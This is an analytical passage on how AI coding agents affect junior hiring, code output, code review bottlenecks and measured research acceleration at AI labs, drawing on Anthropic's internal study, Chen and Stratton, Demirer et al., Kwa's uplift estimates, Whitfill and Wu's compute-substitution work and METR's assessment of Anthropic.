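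If juniors had kept their 21% share, the lab would have about 353 of them, 118 more than it does now. If AI is the reason those 118 jobs don't exist, it has substituted for juniors by lowering demand for them, even though the lab employs more of them than before. Juniors looking for work would then have fewer openings, though those already at the lab might not notice.

The company hired fewer juniors than before if its total technical hiring less than tripled between the two periods. A lab that used to hire 100 technical people a year, 27 of them junior, would have to hire 300 to take on 27 juniors at a 9% share. The junior share of technical staff can also fall without any change in hiring, because promoting a junior engineer lowers it even if nobody joins or leaves.

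The study shows that Anthropic's technical staff grew overall, but it can't show how many people the company would have hired without AI. Some managers said they were hiring less, which suggests that the number would have been higher. However, the same models bring in the revenue that pays for the growth. AI could therefore reduce the number of engineers each project needs while increasing the total number the lab employs. A bank that buys Claude would also need fewer engineers per project, but it wouldn't necessarily employ more in total.

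### Other explanations for the fall in junior hiring

Companies change whom they hire as they mature, whether or not they use AI. A firm that triples in a year has little time to train beginners and may need people who can lead teams immediately. But a maturing company might equally have started to hire more graduates, as large technology firms usually do. It is also unclear why maturity would change the hiring of engineers but not of salespeople.

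A stronger pool of applicants is a more serious alternative explanation for the decline in junior hiring. Anthropic is far better known than in early 2025, so experienced engineers who would once have ignored it may now apply. If enough of them do, fewer juniors will be hired, even if managers are still happy to hire them. The drop in junior adverts counts somewhat against this, because a company writes an advert before it knows who will answer. But recruiters who expect strong senior candidates may not advertise for juniors. Anthropic's fame might also attract more senior engineers than senior accountants, which would explain the difference between departments.

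The timing and the pattern across jobs both suggest that AI caused much of the slowdown in junior hiring. Junior adverts fell most sharply after December 2025, around when managers noticed what the newer models could do. 华尔街见闻 also reports that junior numbers grew more slowly in roles where staff used Claude for more complex work. But the study period begins ten months before managers started discussing the change, so any fall during 2025 needs another explanation, or at least one that involves less deliberate decisions by managers.

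Managers may also be acting on what they expect AI to do rather than what it can do now. A companion survey described by Zhou asked 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 American adults about AI in 2030. On average, the employees expected it to be doing 75% of their work by then, compared with 28% among the public. A manager who shares the employees' view has little reason to spend two years training a junior for work they expect a model to do soon. AI would still be the cause of the fall in hiring, but the fall would be poor evidence that current models can do a junior's job. Hiring fewer juniors could also prove a mistake if the forecast is wrong.

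Critics quoted in the Guardian questioned Anthropic's motives. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said the study came "from the perspective of a company that wants to sell shares", and noted that no outside auditor had assessed it. Some AI researchers saw it as an attempt to raise the company's valuation. The newspaper reported that Anthropic could list on the stock market as soon as November. The company published the study a day after promising 5% of its shares to the "public good". Anthropic didn't respond to the Guardian's request for comment.

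Anthropic has a commercial motive to report that Claude can do engineers' work, because such evidence also advertises Claude. That motive affects some findings more than others. The junior shares are simple counts from personnel records, and the main way to make them look favorable would be to choose a convenient definition of "junior" or a convenient starting month. A company has far more room to choose an impressive measure when it reports agent hours and commits. The explanation for the hiring figures deserves the most suspicion, because investors would rather hear that AI made juniors unnecessary than that the company had little time to train them.

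The study also includes an admission that a pure advertisement would have left out: of the measures it lists to protect Anthropic's staff, such as giving them shares and moving them to new roles, "none directly address the slowdown in junior hires". Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute largely accepts the facts but criticises the policy, calling it "shortsighted" to move development work to AI while hiring fewer beginners. Hochstein similarly worries that an industry without junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones.

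Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University raised a different objection with the Guardian. In Frank's research, jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Frank also said that some companies are shedding staff they hired during the pandemic, and that some bosses blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. These are good reasons to doubt that AI explains the whole job market, but they don't fit Anthropic well, because it was still very small during the pandemic and was tripling in size rather than laying people off.

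Anthropic's follow-up study, *Working with AI* (2026), suggests that the pattern isn't unique to a lab preparing to sell shares. Three of the same four researchers and their colleagues drew on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Those companies don't share Anthropic's rapid growth, so this is some evidence that AI is the cause. However, they are Anthropic's customers, and their staff may be as inclined as Anthropic's own to credit AI.

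### OpenAI, Google and Meta

Less is known about the other labs, and much of it comes from press interviews. The clearest contrast with Anthropic is Meta, which laid off one in ten of its staff, as Allwork.Space (2026) reports. Meta had been using tools such as Claude, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that AI will let smaller teams do more. But neither fact shows that AI was doing the work of the people laid off, because a company can also cut staff to pay for chips or to close unwanted projects.

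Meta was moving employees into AI work at the same time. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder, not easier* (2026), based on BBC interviews, quotes a current and a former employee who said colleagues called this being "drafted". The former employee said people who refused had to quit. Some of the new teams were building systems for software engineering and ways to measure how well models do work that people normally do. Meta has reportedly softened the practice since. The teams most like those of a frontier lab may therefore have grown during a large layoff, so the company-wide figure is a poor guide to what happened to AI researchers.

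At OpenAI, a former technical employee described "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. That person left in 2025, before the most capable agents arrived, and didn't attribute the layoffs to AI. None of these accounts includes staff numbers for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or the share of their hires who are junior, so they can't show whether either lab has followed Anthropic.

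There is more evidence on working hours, and it doesn't suggest that labs are running out of work for people. Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic told the BBC that major development pushes could last weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. The former OpenAI employee had worked at least 70 hours most weeks, and said hours at another AI startup were closer to 50 or 60 outside busy periods. OpenAI has encouraged other companies to try a four-day week, but didn't try one itself while this employee was there.

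Amin Shali left Google in May 2026 after internal engineering systems began to fail more often. Shali said the company had moved processors and memory to AI projects, and that engineers on other teams often had to work through the night to deal with the disruption. This is one person's account and concerns Google in general rather than Google DeepMind, but it describes one way AI can create work for engineers who aren't involved in building it.

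People who agree to talk to a reporter about overwork are not a random sample, and employees at AI labs worked long hours before they had agents. But the interviews are consistent with Anthropic's study, in which one employee described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. Neil Thompson, who studies innovation at MIT, told the BBC that even genuine time savings could be lost to making the changes and checking that they worked. Competition between the labs probably matters at least as much. If an engineer now produces more per hour, a lab competing with others has more reason to ask for extra hours. Although this doesn't make the engineer's job easier, one would expect a lab to act this way if AI complements its workers.

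## How faster coding becomes more research, and where the gain is lost

Labs write code to run experiments, train models and serve customers. Before new code can do any of this, someone has to review it, fit it into the rest of the system and deploy it. Pass-through is the share of a gain at one stage of work that reaches final output. If agents raise the amount of code by 30% and finished software by 10%, the pass-through is a third. The lost two-thirds of the gain matters for jobs as well as output, because the bottleneck is often a stage that people still do themselves.

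### From code to finished software

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured this loss at 718 firms. Their data come from Jellyfish, whose software shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. The data cover about 300 million events, such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026.

The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare the change in each firm's output after adoption with the change over the same months at firms that adopted later or not at all. This works only if the two groups would have developed in the same way without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long a firm takes to complete security checks, legal approval and pilots, which has little to do with how fast it is growing. That seems reasonable, though a firm that rushes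 the approvals may be changing other things at the same time.

Early coding assistants raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, all significant. These are averages for whole firms, including staff who hardly used the tools, so the gains for frequent users were probably larger.

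To measure finished software, Chen and Stratton counted the issues and epics that teams completed in Jira, a program for tracking work. An issue is a single task, which a team closes once the code is in use, and an epic is a whole feature or project. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but chance could explain the increases. The estimates rule out an increase above 12%, so at most about 40% of the 30% gain in lines of code carried over to finished software. Teams might have taken on bigger issues, which would hide some of the gain. To check, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time.

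Most of the loss seems to happen in code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The higher revision rate makes the problem much worse than the extra volume alone would. Suppose a team writes 100 changes a week and 10% need a second round of review, which makes 110 rounds. With agents, it writes 123 changes and 20% need a second round, which makes about 148. The team writes 23% more code, but review work rises by 34%. If the reviewers still have time for only 110 rounds, they can approve about 92 changes a week, down from 100 before the team had agents.

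*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found an even steeper loss among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The study matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows the increases about five to seven months after developers began using agents that work alongside them, such as Claude Code.

| What they counted | Increase |
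|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Files changed | 187% |
| Commits | 109% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases | 20% |

A 741% rise means about 8.4 times as many lines of code, close to the eightfold increase at Anthropic, but these developers put out only 1.2 times as many releases. Releases vary in size, so the count may miss some improvement, and public GitHub projects are not much like a lab's private code. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to treat eight times the code as anything like eight times the output.

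Even finished software may find no users. Monthly releases of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but Demirer and colleagues found that the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. A lab's internal tools can also go unused.

The data in both studies end in early 2026, before the strongest current models. Agents were already helping at later stages than autocomplete, which only speeds up typing. An agent that works by itself can also open a pull request. Demirer and colleagues expect the bottleneck to keep moving towards the end of the process as the tools improve.

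### Whether AI reviewers remove the limit

If people can't review code fast enough, a lab can have AI review it too. Anthropic and OpenAI already run automated checks on proposed changes. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that companies should go further and drop the human reviewer, because agents can serve every purpose of code review more cheaply and at higher volume. He sees having agents write code that a person must approve as a dead end, because human approval gives little assurance and can't keep up with the agents.

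A more cautious approach is to add an AI reviewer and keep the human one. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied the AI reviewer that GitHub introduced in February 2025. They compared 689 maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project) who adopted it with 1,902 who never used it. The adopters then reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. Contributors had responded to quicker feedback by sending in more work. The increase from human contributors faded after about a month and later reversed, but automated accounts kept sending more.

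The AI reviewer did speed up some decisions. At any given moment, a pull request from a person was about 4% more likely to be merged if the AI had reviewed it, while one from an automated account was about 21% less likely. The advantage of AI review shrank as changes got larger. Nearly all of the automated accounts followed fixed rules, for example to update outside software that a project uses. AI agents sent only 1.7% of all pull requests, so the study is weak evidence about how well AI reviews other AI's work.

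*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that came closer to what Monperrus recommends. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and put no limit on the use of AI tools. The company reached the target in April 2026. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, AI reviewed more of them than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Engineers didn't have to reverse or repair merged changes any more often than before.

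This is fairly encouraging for AI review. The company handled twice the volume with much less human attention per change, and the usual signs of bad code didn't get worse. But errors in research code don't always lead to repairs. If an agent accidentally trains one of two models on slightly more data than the other, the experiment still produces a believable result. Nobody reverses the change, and the lab may spend weeks building on a false conclusion. AI reviewers can probably replace people sooner for code that fails visibly than for code whose only output is a number.

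At this company, He et al. also found that the gains were concentrated in newer parts of the code, with hardly any in the oldest. A lab should therefore expect agents to help more with new experimental code than with the long-lived systems that run its clusters.

### How much research the extra code is worth

Even if all the code gets through review, coding is only part of research. Economists use a production function to describe how coding and the rest of the work combine. Let C be the amount of code a researcher produces, N the amount of other work, and Y the research that results, with all three set to 1 before AI.

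The most pessimistic version is fixed proportions:

Y = min(C, N)

The scarcer input then limits research. If every experiment needs one script and one careful review of the results, a second script is useless until somebody has time to review its results carefully.

The Cobb-Douglas function is more forgiving:

Y = C^a × N^(1 − a)

Here a is the share of time spent on coding before AI. More code always helps, but each additional unit adds less. If a is 0.5, every doubling of code raises research by 41%. Extra code can partly make up for a shortage of thought, since a researcher who can't work out which of five settings is best can write a script that tries them all.

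Both are special cases of the constant-elasticity function that combined technology with human skill earlier:

Y = (aC^ρ + (1 − a)N^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0, the function requires inputs in fixed proportions, and at σ = 1 it becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is above 1, the inputs are good substitutes.

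Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, half of them on coding, and AI makes coding eight times faster but helps with nothing else. If the research still needs the same mix of coding and other work, a week's worth of coding now takes 2.5 hours and the rest still takes 20, for a total of 22.5 hours. In a 40-hour week, the researcher therefore gets 40 ÷ 22.5 = 1.78 times as much done. Even if coding took no time, the other work would still take 20 hours, so output could at most double.

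With Cobb-Douglas, the researcher does best by continuing to spend half the week on coding. That produces eight times the code and the same amount of other work, so research rises to √(8 × 1) = 2.83 times its old level. The table adds two other values of σ, using the best division of the week for each.

| σ | Research | Code | Share of week spent coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.78× | 1.78× | 11% |
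| 0.5 | 2.18× | 4.2× | 26% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.83× | 8× | 50% |
| 2 | 4.5× | 14.2× | 89% |

The same eightfold speed-up leads to very different jobs. With fixed proportions, the researcher nearly stops coding and spends the week on judgement and planning. At σ = 2, the researcher does little except produce code with AI, and a lab with agents that code well by themselves would need that person much less.

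### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR used these functions to estimate the research uplift implied by Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code. Kwa used "uplift" in the stricter sense of researchers doing everything faster, not only coding.

The simplest version of the argument assumes that a merged line is worth as much as it was before 2025, that coding used to take half of a researcher's time (roughly the median answer among people Kwa asked), and that AI speeds up nothing else. A Cobb-Douglas model then gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.83.

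One might expect this answer to depend heavily on σ, as it does in the table above. It doesn't, because Anthropic reported how much code its staff produce, and the table starts from how fast they produce it. If s is the speed-up per hour of coding, U the uplift and M the increase in code, then

U = (a × s^(σ − 1) + 1 − a)^(1/(σ − 1)) and M = s^σ × U^(1 − σ)

If M is 8 and σ is 0.5, coding must have become about 23 times faster, researchers now spend only 17% of their time on it, and the uplift is 2.75. If σ is 2 instead, coding is only 4.8 times faster but takes up 83% of their time, and the uplift is 2.91. The uplifts are similar because coding speeds up much more in the case where it is less useful.

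Fixed proportions can't produce the eightfold figure, because a researcher who gains nothing from surplus code would never write more than twice as much. At σ = 0.3, reaching that figure would require a speed-up of more than a hundredfold, with researchers coding for 3.5% of their time. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that σ is probably above 0.5.

The result is much more sensitive to the share of time that was spent on coding. The Cobb-Douglas uplift falls to 1.87 if that share is 30% and rises to 4.29 if it is 70%. Kwa acknowledges being quite unsure of the share, which Anthropic could settle by surveying its staff about how they used to spend their time.

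Kwa also estimated the uplift without assuming that AI speeds up all code equally. AI probably helps less with high-stakes code, such as the code for a large training run, than with a quick script. In one version, AI speeds up low-stakes code 27-fold but high-stakes code only threefold, so many of the additional lines are less valuable. When Kwa also corrected for AI's wordiness, the uplift was around 2. Kwa's central estimate, for coding agents alone, is about 2.5.

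Most objections are about how much the extra code is worth. With Nate Rush's lower estimate of 2.5 times as much useful code, the same Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of only 1.58. One commenter pointed out that much of Anthropic's new code is for products such as Claude Code. Writing it may make sense for the business, but it doesn't speed up research. The same commenter suspected that engineers merge more code because the amount they merge is so visible, even though Anthropic says it doesn't reward them for it. Another commenter, who builds software with agents, said the main bottleneck was now good product ideas. Agents let their team test more ideas, but the team found good ones about as often as before.

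A subtler objection is that the argument assumes researchers use their time well. Kwa reasons that they wouldn't write eight times as much code unless it was worth the time, so σ can't be very low. Someone who already believed σ was low could instead conclude that the researchers are wasting time. Kwa grants that coding with agents is fun and that people may do too much of it.

Demirer and colleagues give this objection some support. They fitted the constant-elasticity function to the loss at each stage of software production and got σ = 0.25, well below what Kwa considers plausible. If the work coming into a stage doubles while the human effort there stays the same, its output rises by 43%. If the incoming work rises eightfold, output rises by 58%, and no increase can raise it by more than 59%.

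The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Demirer and colleagues fitted their model to autocomplete, and it describes how code becomes a release when nobody moves to the later stages to help. They warn that the model is very simplified, and agents raised files, commits and pull requests by more than it predicts. Kwa's estimate assumes that researchers can switch from coding to other work whenever that becomes more useful. But an uplift of 2 or more requires most of the extra code to be worth having, and evidence from outside the labs suggests that a lot of it isn't. If AI helps only with code, an uplift between 1.5 and 2.5 seems more likely than 2.83. Any help with reading results or planning experiments would add to that.

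### Why experiments limit what extra labour can do

Anthropic's own estimate looks lower. In April 2026 the company said that AI was speeding up its overall progress by well short of a factor of two. Kwa sees no conflict, because progress depends on computing power as well as on people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested that the speed of progress might be roughly

(labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

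If researchers work 2.83 times as fast with the same chips, progress is 1.77 times as fast. To double the pace of progress, they would have to work about 3.5 times as fast.

Chips matter this much because to find out whether a new training method works, researchers have to train a model with it and compare the result with the old method's. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so the most informative tests also need the most chips. If a lab has enough chips for ten large tests a month, doubling the number of researchers gives it twice as many ideas to choose from, but it can still run only ten tests.

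Agents also need chips to run on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the computing power that runs AI workers, which can replace human researchers, from the computing power for experiments, which may make both human and AI researchers more useful. The paper models only the first and leaves the choice between them to future research, but a lab can't avoid that choice. If it has 100,000 chips, with 90,000 running experiments and 10,000 running agents, doubling the number of agents means running 11% fewer experiments.

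### How well labour can stand in for chips

A lab that fills up with AI researchers can keep speeding up if they can get the same results with fewer chips by working harder; otherwise, it will hit a limit. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether researchers can make this substitution, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They used the constant-elasticity function again, this time with research computing power K and staff H as inputs.

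They inferred σ from how labs respond to prices. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers. A lab that can easily swap one for the other should respond by using far more computing power per researcher. If w is the wage and r the price of computing power, a lab that keeps its costs down will follow

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

For example, if wages double relative to the price of computing power and the lab then uses four times as much of it per researcher, σ is 2.

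The estimate was 2.58, which makes labour and computing power good substitutes. But the largest models grew enormously over those years, so a near-full-size experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted the near-full-size experiments a lab could run instead of its raw computing power, the estimate dropped to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour and experiments must be used in fixed proportions.

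These numbers have opposite implications for a lab that gets ten times as much research labour, from AI or from people, but no more chips. If labour and chips have equal weight, the lab's effective research effort rises 4.6-fold at σ = 2.58, 3.2-fold at σ = 1, and not at all at σ = 0.

The data are too poor to choose between the two estimates. There are only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, and the headcounts include sales and office staff. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for most labs' research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption implies that the number of full-size experiments a lab could run never changed, and they admit that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is shaky too, falling to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and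 to 0.89 with a different way of pricing computing power. Below 1, the inputs are no longer good substitutes, and a shortage of one limits the gain from adding more of the other.

The value of σ also determines what full automation could achieve. If σ is above 1, progress speeds up by itself as long as AI labour grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites central estimates from three areas of AI research, under which AI labour would grow fast enough for this. If σ is below 1, progress could speed up without limit only if it would also do so with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

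Later work hasn't settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, still lists computing power for experiments as only a possible bottleneck. It calls for labs to publish how they divide their research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI models. It also roughly calculates whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. That would require each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper estimates the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents came out, and rising.

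### Getting more from each experiment

The usual reply to the argument about chips is that better researchers need fewer experiments. Suppose a lab has enough chips to run ten large tests a month, and one in five of the ideas it tests works. It makes two improvements a month. If its researchers get better at choosing ideas and half of them work, it makes five with the same chips. Better researchers can also catch more bugs before a run starts, stop hopeless runs early, and design one test that answers two questions.

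They can also run smaller tests. Whitfill and Wu point out that if researchers can predict the behaviour of a full-size model from one that needs a thousandth of the computing power, they can run a thousand experiments with the computing power they would have used for one. But people already do this, so it changes the outlook only if AI becomes better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

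Faster training code does not always let a lab run more large experiments. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%, and participants in METR's pilot also sped up a training script. A lab that halves the computing time needed for training can run twice as many experiments of a given size. But if it uses the savings to train a main model that is twice as demanding, an experiment near that model's size takes as much computing time as before.

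This reply is sound, but it depends on a different skill from the one that agents have improved most. Writing code eight times faster does little to save chips, and may use more of them, because researchers can easily test every idea. Saving chips takes judgement about which tests to run. In the surveys at Anthropic, staff thought the models lacked this kind of judgement, among other things.

### When a bottleneck keeps people in work

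A stage that only people can do makes those people more valuable, but it may not take many of them. Demirer and colleagues describe a stage at which agents do the work and people check it as

useful output = min(a, φh)

where a is the amount of work from agents, h is the hours people spend on checking, and φ is the amount that one hour of checking can clear. Without anyone to check it, the agents' work is worth nothing, however good the agents are. But if agents produce 400 changes a week and a person can clear 10 an hour, the lab needs 40 hours of checking. Once the changes are clean enough to clear 20 an hour, it needs 20. Better models therefore reduce the demand for reviewers unless the number of changes grows just as fast, and if φ becomes so large that checking takes no time, the reviewers are no longer needed.

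So far, firms don't seem to have cut staff because of agents. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but their estimate for engineers is much less precise and leaves room for a fall of up to 13.8%. This doesn't settle whether AI replaces engineers, because the firms got little more finished software out of their agents and so had not yet learned how to do the same work with fewer people. If AI reviewers clear the review queue, the firms could build more software or employ fewer people.

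Demirer's advice to managers leaves both possibilities open. Eastwood's MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that he recommends smaller teams, with people moving to the late stages where work piles up, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. A company can retrain its developers for this work or hire others, or it can keep everyone and run more teams.

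A shortage of chips protects staff less than a shortage of reviewers does, because it not only slows research but also limits how much labour of any kind the lab can use. Suppose a lab has enough chips for 100 experiments a week, and each of its 100 researchers codes and runs one. If agents take over the coding and each researcher can then oversee four experiments, 25 researchers are enough to use all the chips. The other 75 are worth their salaries only if they improve the 100 experiments, by choosing them more carefully or learning more from the results. If labour could easily replace chips, the lab would have a use for all 100 researchers and for additional agents, until the agents could do the whole job more cheaply.

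## Whether a lab's research is measurably faster

One can estimate how much AI speeds up a lab's research from the amount of code that staff produce, from what they say about their own work, or from how much faster the lab's models are improving than they used to. The most thorough outside attempt to measure the last of these is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that AI is probably the main reason.

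### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's fuller list of the data, which includes forecasts of a future model's results and separate figures for each kind of training. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

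METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised a company's redactions. Such problems are common when an evaluator depends on a company's goodwill, but they matter more here because readers can't see most of the evidence.

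### From benchmark scores to an acceleration factor

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's own version (AECI) covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

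The index uses item response theory, which examiners also use to compare students who sat different papers. In its standard form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because the method estimates every C and D together, it can rate a model that has taken only some of the tests.

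The formula also shows why easy benchmarks are a problem. If k is 1, moving from 0 to 1 unit above a benchmark's difficulty raises a model's score from 50% to 73%, but moving from 3 to 4 units above raises it only from 95% to 98%. Near the top of a benchmark, a small error in the score therefore becomes a large error in the estimated capability. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to the top, and METR lists this among the reasons it could be wrong.

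A test for acceleration plots each model's index score against its date and fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen point. The acceleration factor is the yearly rise in the index after that point divided by the yearly rise before it. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend on METR's graph as about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the index used to rise by about 15 points a year.

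METR's main analysis estimated that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. At the old rate, the last year's progress would have taken about 23 months. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

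The factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would presumably make 1.9 an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.4 is probably too low for Anthropic.

The conclusion that progress is about twice as fast also rests on other evidence, much of it secret. Most of the METR team agreed with the conclusion, but METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

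### A faster trend or one big jump

A lab's models can gain many points on the index in one year without a lasting change of pace. If the index used to rise by 15 points a year and then rises by 29, the lab may now be improving its models at 29 points a year, or it may have made a one-time jump of 14 points on top of its usual 15. After a second year, the models would have gained a total of 58 points in the first case and 44 in the second.

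Claude Mythos Preview is the obvious candidate for a jump, because it scored far above earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model, suggested that Anthropic might have trained it with more computing power than the usual trend predicts. If so, progress could slow again once computing power returns to its trend.

Mowshowitz accepts that a single jump followed by the old pace can explain the public models' scores, but thinks the newer internal models score too high for that. METR dated models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, so it could put internal and public models on the same timeline. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one of the internal models, which appeared to be stronger than Mythos and which Anthropic didn't plan to release. Adding the recent internal models raised the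 estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

There may have been both a jump and a faster trend. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview and found that a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the data quite well. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to start affecting research raised the ratio to 1.69. These are one reader's fits to a few points with wide error bars, but they suggest that the lasting speedup may be less than 1.9 times. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently.

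### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

Training models with more computing power makes them better even without new ideas. But labs were already increasing computing power quickly before October 2025, and steady growth of this kind produces a steady rise in the index, so it can explain a faster rise only if computing power began to grow faster. METR had Anthropic's figures on computing power and was confident that faster growth in it did not cause the acceleration. dprkay wonders whether METR's finding rules out only a change in the trend and leaves open the possibility that Mythos Preview was a single unusually large model.

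With computing power excluded, the acceleration comes from better methods, which could be due to AI, more or better researchers, or a discovery that made progress easier for everyone. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain and thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is due to AI, then AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times the old pace.

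Researchers interviewed by METR gave different explanations for the speed-up. One said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring. One of the others favoured a factor other than AI, which is redacted in METR's account. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

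Another possible cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. Labs used it to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when these models appeared. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused the faster rise.

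In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, the blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's report by pointing out that the 2024 acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. The pace of progress in Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning later.

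This is a strong objection to reading the benchmark trend as evidence that AI helped, because a doubling of about the same size has already happened without AI's help. The objection also fits METR's view that other factors mattered a great deal in late 2025. METR claims that AI had become the main cause by October 2026, which a graph of index scores can't confirm or refute. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that METR's reasons for this claim are redacted. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version.

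Earlier claims of acceleration in 2026 had similar problems. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, the combined growth rate would have risen even if neither company had sped up.

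### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic could redact anything in the report that wasn't already public. METR could state its overall conclusions, but it says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was allowed to publish a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

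Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers speed up. That is plausible, since a rival could use a measurement of which training methods had improved most. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. McCandlish wrote that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much."

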